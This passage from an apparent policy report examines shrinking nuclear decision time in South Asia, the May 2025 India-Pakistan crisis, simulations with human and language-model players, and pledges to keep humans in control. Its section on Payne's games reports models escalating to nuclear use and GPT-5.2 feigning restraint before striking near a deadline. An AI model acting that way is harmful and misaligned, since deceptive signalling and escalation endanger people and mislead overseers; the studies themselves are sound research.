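or about 5 minutes 20 seconds, and a flight of 100 kilometres takes less than two minutes. On the American schedule for a Russian attack, the president's briefing begins about nine minutes after launch. By then a BrahMos would already have landed. Geography and the missile's engine account for this, and AI has no part in it.

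A radar track also does not show what kind of warhead a missile carries. South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington, describes BrahMos as dual-capable. India officially classes it as conventional, but *Crisis by confusion*, from the Islamabad research institute CISS, argues that its payload of 200 to 300 kilograms leaves room for a compact nuclear warhead. In a crisis, what Pakistani officers think is possible matters more than who is right. Pakistan has its own dual-capable cruise missiles, including the Babur.

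As in China, the older buffer against a misreading was the practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has long assumed that India does this in peacetime, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. Analysts have generally believed the same of Pakistan.

That buffer is weakening in India. SIPRI estimated that by January 2026 India might have begun to put a small number of warheads on a submarine that makes occasional patrols. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* puts the number at 12. India's stockpile had grown to 190 warheads, according to CISS (2026), so about 94 per cent were probably still in storage. India is also placing land-based missiles in sealed canisters, which could let it store them with warheads attached.

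A submarine crew cannot collect warheads from a depot once a crisis begins, so India must give up storing warheads apart from missiles if its patrols are to be useful. But weapons at sea are hard to find, which should make it safer for India's leaders to wait after an uncertain warning. Separate storage still protects both countries from a hasty launch in peacetime, but either could start to move warheads during a crisis.

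### The missile that flew by mistake

On 9 March 2022, when the border was quiet, a BrahMos missile took off in India and crashed in Pakistan. A Pakistani military spokesman said that the air force had detected the missile over India and tracked it until it crashed. By the Pakistani military's timings, it was in the air for about seven minutes. It hit civilian property but killed nobody.

On 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. India later dismissed three air force officers and refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. Pakistani officers doubted that anyone could launch such a missile without detailed planning and political approval. Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, has called the launch a deliberate test of Pakistan's reactions, according to CISS.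 The dismissals are more consistent with an accident, though they do not prove that it was one.

Pakistan did not fire back. South Asian Voices suggests this was because there was only one missile, it was heading for a place of no strategic importance, and the two countries were not fighting. Stanislav Petrov had reasoned in a similar way about the five missiles on his screen in 1983. This reasoning would have been much less reassuring if the Indian missile had been heading for an airbase in the middle of a crisis. India's explanation came far too late to influence a decision made during the flight. To do that, India would have had to call within the first few minutes, and the Pakistanis would have had to believe the explanation.

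### Four days in May

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and attacked it 15 days later. The fullest early account is *Four Days in May* (2025) by the political scientist Christopher Clary, which the Stimson Center published less than three weeks after the ceasefire. The table combines it with the chronology in McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), compiled for BASIC, a British think tank. Times are in Indian Standard Time, half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

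| Date | Aircraft and missiles | Drones | Diplomacy and nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | India hits nine sites after 1 a.m. Pakistan shoots down Indian jets | Pakistani drones begin crossing at night | India says it used a military hotline to explain that its strikes were limited |
| 8 May | Few confirmed strikes | India attacks air defence radars. Pakistan sends more drones at night | US Vice President JD Vance calls the conflict "none of our business" |
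| 9 May | Both sides prepare larger strikes | India says it has destroyed another radar | At about 9.30 p.m. Vance phones India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of escalation |
| 10 May | India hits at least 11 military sites. Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles | Pakistan uses larger attack drones | Pakistan's nuclear authority is reported to be meeting, then a minister denies it. Ceasefire agreed at 3.30 p.m. |

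On the first day, India attacked sites it linked to terrorist groups and avoided Pakistan's armed forces. India may have lost aircraft because this restraint left Pakistan's air defences intact. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six jets. The Stimson Center found evidence that India lost up to four, while Indian officials at the time neither confirmed nor denied any losses. Some outside observers think Pakistan did well because it had connected its ground and airborne sensors to its fighters. If so, multi-domain integration helped the defender, but nobody has established how the jets were lost. Neither side seems to have flown a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace.

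The drone war confused even the people fighting it. India reported several hundred attacks over two nights, and many videos show its air defences firing. Pakistan denied sending any drones until the last night. So when India attacked radars on the morning of 8 May, it thought it was answering an attack, while the Pakistani public saw a new act of aggression. Clary doubts that either side could still have known "whose turn it was" by 10 May.

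Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian airbases. India admitted limited damage at four places, and satellite images showed little or none, so most of Pakistan's missiles probably missed or were shot down. Indian strikes visibly damaged several Pakistani bases. Yet artillery and small arms along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, may have caused most of the deaths.

The cyber operations are much harder to assess. Akhtar writes that both sides carried them out. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* repeats reports that Pakistan disabled parts of India's electricity grid and that India disrupted Pakistani military networks. These claims remain unverified. The essay also treats a Pakistani strike on a BrahMos missile store as fact, although Clary found no images of meaningful damage at any Indian facility.

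### Nuclear signals and a nearby airbase

The most dangerous target was probably Nur Khan, an airbase close to Islamabad, which India hit between 2.30 and 3 a.m. on 10 May. The base is in the same military compound as the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, although the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. A former Indian officer told McClafferty that the location was meant to show that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistani leaders could have taken the strike as preparation to destroy their nuclear command, though how they interpreted it is not publicly known. Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars raised the same entanglement problem.

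At about 8 a.m. Reuters reported, citing the Pakistani military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. Within about three hours the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. The announcement may have been meant to prompt Washington to intervene. Overall, the two sides made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises, and Akhtar reports that neither signalled a higher nuclear alert.

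CNN reported that new intelligence alarmed American officials and led Vance to phone Modi on the evening of 9 May, several hours before the strike on Nur Khan. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the intelligence concerned a BrahMos launch, but debris found in Pakistan suggests that India had been using the missile since 7 May. Clary considers two other possibilities, that Pakistan was preparing ballistic missiles or had changed the readiness of its nuclear weapons, but he has no direct evidence for either.

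India and Pakistan kept to one formal limit, a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, lists of which they exchange every January. A rumour spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, but the Indian Air Force denied it and there is almost no evidence that it happened. The agreement does not cover airbases, even those that might support nuclear forces.

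### Who stopped the fighting

A hotline connects the two armies' directors-general of military operations. According to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, the Pakistani director-general first called at 9.15 a.m. on 10 May, but his Indian counterpart did not take the call. India says he was in meetings, though Clary thinks the government was probably deciding what he should say. The two spoke at 1.15 p.m. and agreed the ceasefire at 3.30 p.m.

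That morning the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and apparently won his agreement to seek a ceasefire. Rubio then told India's foreign minister that Pakistan was willing. India maintains that the ceasefire was bilateral, whereas Pakistan thanked Washington for brokering it. Both accounts are partly right, since Rubio helped bring the two governments to agreement and their officers settled the terms.

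The hotline was useful only once political leaders wanted to stop, and they had time to reach that decision. The missiles took minutes to arrive, but about 12 hours passed between the strike on Nur Khan and the ceasefire. American mediation took up some of those hours, but it might not be available in another crisis, since Vance had wanted to stay out of this one two days earlier.

### The claim of thirty seconds

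Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the government had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos approaching Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. Business Today's *When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan* (2025) traces the figure to an interview with the journalist Hamid Mir. Sanaullah is a politician, and no known military record supports the number. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, another essay in The Defence Horizon Journal, calls reports of such short windows unverified.

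The figure is at least physically possible. By the horizon formula used for the Armavir radar, a ground radar first detects a missile flying at 100 metres from about 41 kilometres away. At 0.9 kilometres a second, the missile reaches the radar about 46 seconds later. Radars nearer the border, or aircraft with radar, could have detected it sooner, and Pakistan says it followed the stray BrahMos of 2022 for its whole flight.

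Even if Sanaullah was right, Pakistan's leaders did not have to choose a nuclear response within 45 seconds. The explosion would show almost at once whether the warhead was nuclear, and one missile could not destroy an arsenal of 170 warheads. If those warheads were in storage, nobody could have launched one in that time. Those 45 seconds mattered for taking cover and trying to shoot the missile down. They would matter for retaliation if Pakistan feared losing its leaders and had no other way to order a launch. That is why a strike so close to the Strategic Plans Division was riskier than one on a remote airfield.

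### Faster than 2016 and 2019?

India had also responded with force to attacks in Kashmir in 2016 and 2019.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that started the crisis | 19 soldiers killed at Uri | 40 paramilitaries killed at Pulwama | 26 people killed near Pahalgam |
| Days before India struck | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| India's first strike | Ground raid across the Line of Control | Air strike near Balakot | Missiles, drones and artillery against nine sites |
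| Pakistan's response | Denied that the raid had happened | Air operation and capture of an Indian pilot | Air combat, drones, then ballistic missiles |
| Main fighting | One night | About two days | Four days |

In these three crises, India waited slightly longer each time before striking, and in 2025 Pakistan had enough warning to close religious schools that India might attack. The crises therefore do not show that the time for diplomacy before the shooting has shrunk dramatically, as *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* argues. The fighting also went on for longer and became more intense, with more weapons in use at once and targets much deeper inside each country.

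The contrast with the 2001–2002 standoff better supports the essay's argument. That crisis lasted for months, and mobilising large armies gave outsiders time to mediate. India can now use long-range missiles and drones to punish Pakistan without assembling an invasion force. This removes the buffer of physical preparation, much as one might fear from Mearsheimer's theory, but precise weapons are enough to explain the change.

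### Little evidence of AI

The best-documented use of AI in May 2025 was propaganda. McClafferty describes deepfakes, including fabricated recordings in which Indian officials apologised to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceded defeat. Her interviewees struggled to tell reliable reports from false ones. However, there is no evidence that a deepfake changed a military decision, and much of the misinformation did not need AI. One video that supposedly showed the attack on the Kirana Hills was old footage from another conflict.

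India reportedly attacked radars with Israeli Harpy and Harop drones. A Harpy can search for a radar and dive at it without further orders, but it homes in on the radar's signals, a technique much older than modern machine learning. Either country may have used AI to analyse intelligence or choose targets without disclosing it. No public evidence shows that AI shortened the crisis or anyone's decision time.

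### Luck, skill or a working buffer

Akhtar thinks India and Pakistan have "virtually no escalatory buffer" left once they cross certain thresholds. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* accepts that nuclear deterrence still prevents all-out war, but argues that faster weapons and simultaneous fighting in several domains are making conflicts below that level unmanageable.

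South Asian Voices points out that Pakistan has twice faced missiles that might have been nuclear and has not misread either as a nuclear attack. In 2025 it also responded with conventional Fatah ballistic missiles rather than its long-range cruise missiles. This looks like deliberate restraint, but Pakistan may not have had its dual-capable Ra'ad cruise missile ready to use. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen and Korda, 2025) found no evidence that the Ra'ad had been deployed by July 2025. Pakistan may also have expected American pressure to end the fighting before it needed anything more powerful.

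As with the Cold War false alarms, two safe outcomes are weak evidence of the size of the risk, but how the episodes ended is more informative. In 2022 the Pakistanis could recognise that a lone missile in peacetime was unlikely to be an attack. In 2025 both governments chose targets with some care, and India did not gather ground forces for an invasion, which might have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines.

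Nuclear deterrence held and probably limited what India was willing to attempt, but conventional deterrence failed several times in four days. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent the Indian strikes, and larger strikes followed on 10 May despite the losses of 7 May. *Stability under pressure* (2026), from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), nevertheless warns against calling the crisis a collapse of deterrence. It describes India as testing the lower levels of escalation on the assumption that Pakistan will absorb the punishment.

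That assumption may be more dangerous than the speed of the missiles. McClafferty found that Indians tended to believe they had shown there was room for conventional war below the nuclear threshold, while Pakistanis believed they had eliminated it. Each side thinks it kept control, so each may take a bigger risk next time. One interviewee expected the next confrontation to start where the last one ended on 10 May.

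### New forces on both sides

Two days after the ceasefire, Modi announced that India would answer future terrorist attacks with force and would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Dawn's *Nuclear aide vows ‘Quid Pro Quo Plus’ response to Indian aggression* (2025) reports that Mazhar Jamil, another adviser to Pakistan's nuclear authority, promised in October 2025 to continue a policy of "Quid Pro Quo Plus". The phrase implies a response somewhat larger than the attack. If both governments keep these promises, neither will be willing to let the other have the last strike.

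Pakistan has also created an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. According to Dawn, Kidwai said in Islamabad that it would raise the nuclear threshold by adding a layer between ordinary fighting and nuclear use. It could also reduce uncertainty about whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead, because separate organisations would control conventional and nuclear missiles. But Indian officers would not know from radar which organisation had launched a missile, and a larger conventional force could put many more missiles in the air.

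Pakistan has also changed who controls its nuclear forces. A 2025 constitutional amendment gave the Chief of Defence Forces control of nuclear operations, according to IANS's *Pakistan's nuclear posturing continues to raise serious security concerns* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of an opinion article. The summary adds that Pakistan is now the only nuclear power to entrust nuclear use to a single officer, which would mean it has lost a layer of approval. Authority over use goes further than control of operations, and an Indian summary of an opinion article is weak evidence for it.

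Pakistan's foreign ministry said in June 2026 that it was not surprised by the report of Indian warheads at sea, according to ARY News' *Pakistan not surprised by India's nuclear warhead deployment* (2026). By October Pakistan's tone had hardened. The Express Tribune's *No to strategic imbalance* (2026) quotes two advisers to the nuclear authority saying Pakistan would "review and reconsider all options for appropriate deployments". They did not say it would mount warheads on missiles in peacetime. If Pakistan did that with its land-based missiles, its leaders could for the first time answer a five-minute warning with a nuclear launch, and Sanaullah's 30 seconds would become much more dangerous.

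## Simulated crises with human and AI players

In a simulated crisis, researchers can in principle change the deadline or the machines, keep everything else the same, and see whether people or AI models choose differently. They can't do this with a real crisis, such as by rerunning the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 with slower missiles. However, most simulations have changed several things at once or had nothing to compare their results with.

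### President for a few minutes

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a nuclear expert at a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. Participants are sworn in as president of the United States and then learn that nuclear missiles appear to be approaching. They can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill 5 million to 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a Guardian reporter's account, describes a countdown and a general who warns that the land-based missiles will soon be lost. Participants have 15 minutes in some accounts and seven or eight in others, perhaps because the accounts start counting at different points.

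Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. About two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when advisers warned them that the alarm might be false, according to *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's interview with Weiner. In December 2021 Kütt had told the Guardian that very few people chose not to respond, which suggests a higher share, though he may have been including visitors to the public demonstrations. The project promised results for 2024, but the archive entry for its transcripts, *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), listed no publication, so the two-thirds is best treated as a rough figure.

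Weiner told Riles that people under pressure fell back on learned habits and phrases, and tried to protect military assets more than lives. The countdown encouraged this because it applied only to the silo missiles, not the submarines. In a 2025 lecture reported by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner argued that leaders may form their preferences on the spot, whereas deterrence theory assumes they weigh the options.

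The launch rate probably overstates how readily a president would respond to an alarm outside a crisis. In the earlier example of a very good sensor, one alarm raised the chance of a real attack from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 per cent. But somebody who has just put on a headset to experience a nuclear crisis might think an attack as likely as not before hearing any alarm, and the same alarm would then raise the chance to 99.9 per cent. The simulation is better evidence of how a president would respond to an alarm during a confrontation, when he or she would also be expecting an attack.

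The study also provides little evidence about the effect of haste. No group in the published descriptions had an hour to decide, so nobody knows how many participants would still have launched with that much time.

Weiner has since found that the list of options also affects what people choose. In a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, some people chose from a list of nuclear strikes and others from the same list with "don't launch" added. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, and those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Everyone was free to refuse, but apparently these people did not think of it unless it was listed. Advisers could add the option to a real president's briefing without using up any decision time.

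### Autonomous weapons at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory 2020 RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, drew on a wargame about a conventional conflict in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game.

The players also tried to show resolve by changing how much their systems could do without a person. As with Schelling's driver who throws away the steering wheel, nobody may then be able to stop a mistake.

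The other side may also miss the message, because it has to infer the setting from how the ships and aircraft behave. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly attempts to calm a crisis. It also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, probably because an attacker who kills a crew has more reason to fear retaliation than one who sinks a drone.

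All of this comes from one wargame, with no comparison game using slower systems. The organisers also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so the escalation partly reflects their assumptions. The game shows that people who know the dangers of fast systems can still escalate unintentionally when using them, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

Keeping people at the controls would not remove the problem. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a later wargame of a South China Sea crisis in which the United States and China both deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. Remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working. Like the crew of the Vincennes, operators might have the authority to hold fire but lack the information to know that they should.

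### Language models as leaders

Two studies from 2024 moved these experiments from people to large language models. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented countries. Most escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

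The most detailed study since then is *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked like this:

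1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once, so neither side could wait to see what the other did.
5. The side that had escalated further gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions.
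6. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the model that suffered the accident knew it was one.

The models chose from about 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne gave them for his analysis. Nuclear threats and alerts started at 125 points, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a strategic nuclear strike at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000. A large enough lead in territory won the game outright.

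### What the deadlines changed

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline, such as turn 12, 15 or 20. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Typical peak of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | About 850 in both |
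| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 175 open-ended, 900 with a deadline |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | Varied widely |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without one, it usually signalled and showed restraint, and its opponents learned that they could safely push harder. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline, and lost several deadline games because it predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay cautious.

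In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a record of restraint against Gemini. On turn 18 it signalled a serious escalation but took only conventional action. On turn 19, shortly before the deadline, it chose a broad campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. An accident then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

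GPT-5.2 started two all-out wars, both by accident. In the second case, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one of the highest steps below all-out war, before an accident escalated the conflict further. Gemini started the only deliberate all-out war, and Claude never started one. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, but Payne set their frequency, so the figure doesn't show how often real forces misfire. The same accident does far more damage high on the ladder. An accident that adds three steps to a border skirmish leads to a bigger skirmish, but one that adds three steps to a tactical nuclear campaign can destroy both countries. Even a leader who escalates "in a controlled way" therefore reduces the buffer between an accident and all-out war.

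Under Payne's deadlines, a side that was behind would soon lose for good, so it had little to lose by gambling. The deadlines did not reduce the time for thinking, since a model could reason as fully about its last move as about its first. The pressure was closer to Japan's in 1941, or to that on a president whose silos are about to be destroyed, than to the pressure on Stanislav Petrov, who had minutes to work out whether an alarm was real. The participants in The Nuclear Biscuit faced both kinds of pressure at once.

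The sample is also very small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have been in the eight deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. The chance of all four of Claude's losses falling in its deadline games is also about 3 per cent. This is suggestive, but the two results largely overlap because Claude and GPT-5.2 played six of their games against each other. Claude won all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline.

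The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. They included scenarios about regime survival and fear of a first strike, which might provoke escalation however long the game lasted. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, though he thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline mattered. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would be an easy way to test this.

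### A game that rewards escalation

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of all Payne's games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred and that the taboo against nuclear use, which has held among people since 1945, hardly restrained the models.

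The rules explain some of this. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, so a concession would normally have brought it closer to defeat. The models could also see the results of earlier turns. Real leaders care about much more than who is ahead when the crisis ends, so they sometimes gain from a concession, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both did in 1962. The simulated countries had no voters, allies or cities whose loss would make a victory pointless.

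Two cautious players could still avoid a war under these rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about protecting an ally, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne suggests that two sides may escalate faster when both have credible threats. But he had only one game of each kind, and the scenarios differed, so the comparison is weak evidence.

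Payne attributes GPT-5.2's behaviour to training on human ratings, which tend to reward peaceful answers. He thinks this training set a high threshold for escalation, which the model could still cross when facing certain defeat. This explanation fits GPT-5.2's behaviour, including its habit of limiting its strikes to military targets, but Payne says he cannot prove it without access to OpenAI's training. Whatever the cause, a model that looks restrained in one test may behave very differently in another, so buyers should include tests in which it is about to lose.

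### Eight models asked for advice

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which CSIS and the company Scale AI published in August 2026, has a much larger sample but no long game. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Jensen and colleagues turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was deciding and adding sentences to the text. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. The models had to recommend one action from a short list, so their role was closer to an adviser's than a leader's.

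In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these responses recommended threats rather than use. Which model looks safest depends on the measure, because Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of responses, but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

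This differs sharply from Payne's games, in almost all of which players used nuclear weapons. Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. The average game lasted about 16 turns and so involved 31 decisions, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each would give a chance of about 47 per cent over the whole game. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and from each side's escalation provoking the other's.

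Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. The scenarios did not vary how long the decision-maker had to decide.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Some of this inconsistency may reflect the normal randomness in the models' answers, which the researchers left switched on. A model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt would match in all five runs about 44 per cent of the time. But it would also match in at least four runs 84 per cent of the time, and the real figure was 67 per cent. So the models' answers were probably consistent on some prompts and close to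 random on others.

A model's answer can change when researchers repeat the same question, and a game built from dozens of answers can change much more. In Payne's study, each pairing of models generally played each scenario once, so a second tournament might produce a different winner.

Newer models have superseded all three of Payne's players and several models in the benchmark, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models are more capable, but that does not show whether they would escalate more or less.

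### How much carries over to a real crisis

No government is known to want a language model to command its forces. Payne says that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. The models that armed forces use summarise reports and suggest courses of action, as Claude did within Maven, so their influence depends on how officials treat the suggestions. The experiments on automation bias show that people vary widely in how they treat such advice, but neither Payne's study nor the benchmark had a person decide whether to act on the model's answer.

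Everyone in a simulation also knows, or can guess, that nobody will die. Some of Weiner and Kütt's participants may have launched out of curiosity. Payne suggests that the models lacked the fear that made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful in 1962, but people in headsets lack most of it too. Both kinds of study therefore probably exaggerate how willing a real leader would be to use nuclear weapons. They could instead understate how willing a humiliated or furious leader would be, since those feelings are just as hard to reproduce.

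The instructions given to the models also shape the results. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and the other as worried about looking weak. Gemini's statement that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait" partly repeated its brief. One of Claude's explanations for pressing an attack quoted the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each kept its style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but not that any of them would behave the same way with a different brief. In work that Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

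Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than its totals, which depend heavily on how the researchers built the simulation. Such totals include the claims that two-thirds of people would launch and that AI uses nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of crises. The finding that more people decline to launch when "don't launch" is a listed option is more reliable, because the groups with and without that option faced the same artificial situation.

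### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies tests the central claim about decision time. To test it, researchers would need to give people the same warning and evidence, but randomly assign them, say, five or 30 minutes to decide. Some warnings would have to be real and others false alarms, so that they could count both kinds of mistake. Only half of each group would have an AI system to summarise the sensor data, and that system would sometimes have to be wrong.

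Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the launch rate from two-thirds to a half, researchers would need about 130 people under each time limit. The total would be more than twice the 107 experts in the 2024 wargame, but far smaller than the sample in most opinion surveys. Retired officials and officers would be harder to recruit than students, but would make the results more useful.

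To test language models under time pressure, researchers could limit how much a model may reason before it answers, because a limit in minutes would mean little. The benchmark gave every model the same reasoning limit, so it cannot show whether a lower one would lead to more escalation.

If people with five minutes and an AI summary did as well as people with 30 minutes and no summary, that would support the view that AI can give leaders back some of their time. If the people with the AI summary launched on more false alarms than people with five minutes and no AI, that would be the first direct evidence that the software makes a short deadline more dangerous.

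## Promises and proposals to preserve human control and time

Most nuclear-armed governments have promised in some form that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise can keep the decision with a person, but that person also needs reliable information and enough time to question it. Other measures, such as storing warheads away from missiles, could add hours for making the decision, but they are harder to agree on because each side worries about being slower than the other.

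### What governments have promised

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly quoted these words in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The leaders' political statement has no legal force and provides no way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision, so either country may let software detect an attack, estimate its size and draw up the president's options.

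People could disagree even about whether a human made the decision. Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand" in which a president would approve responses in advance and a machine would later choose among them. A government could claim that this kept the decision under human control.

France and Britain go further and say they will keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. The United States joined them in a similar statement in 2022. This wording also covers the information behind the decision, although a government could argue that an officer glancing at the output of warning software is enough to satisfy it. India told the UN in October 2025 that human judgement is essential in military uses of AI generally, according to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Delhi think tank ORF.

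American law is narrower than the 2022 statement. The defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That protects the last step, after the president has decided. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a stricter bill, which would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

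The most recent promise is also the vaguest. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers conventional war as well, but a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it. Bessent gave only the American account, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

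### Resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. It has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
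2. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they put the policies into practice.
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands". It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

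RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. Russia thought the Assembly should have waited until the nuclear powers had discussed the subject among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks outside NC3 and to recognise that states differ in how they run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

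The complaint about benefits is partly fair, because the resolution mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament but not that it could help officers recognise a false alarm. But the text does not forbid AI in warning systems, and Britain and France had already promised much of what it calls for. They probably objected more to other states setting the rules. RSIS thinks that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations. Klare reports that the American delegation criticised a broader resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime".

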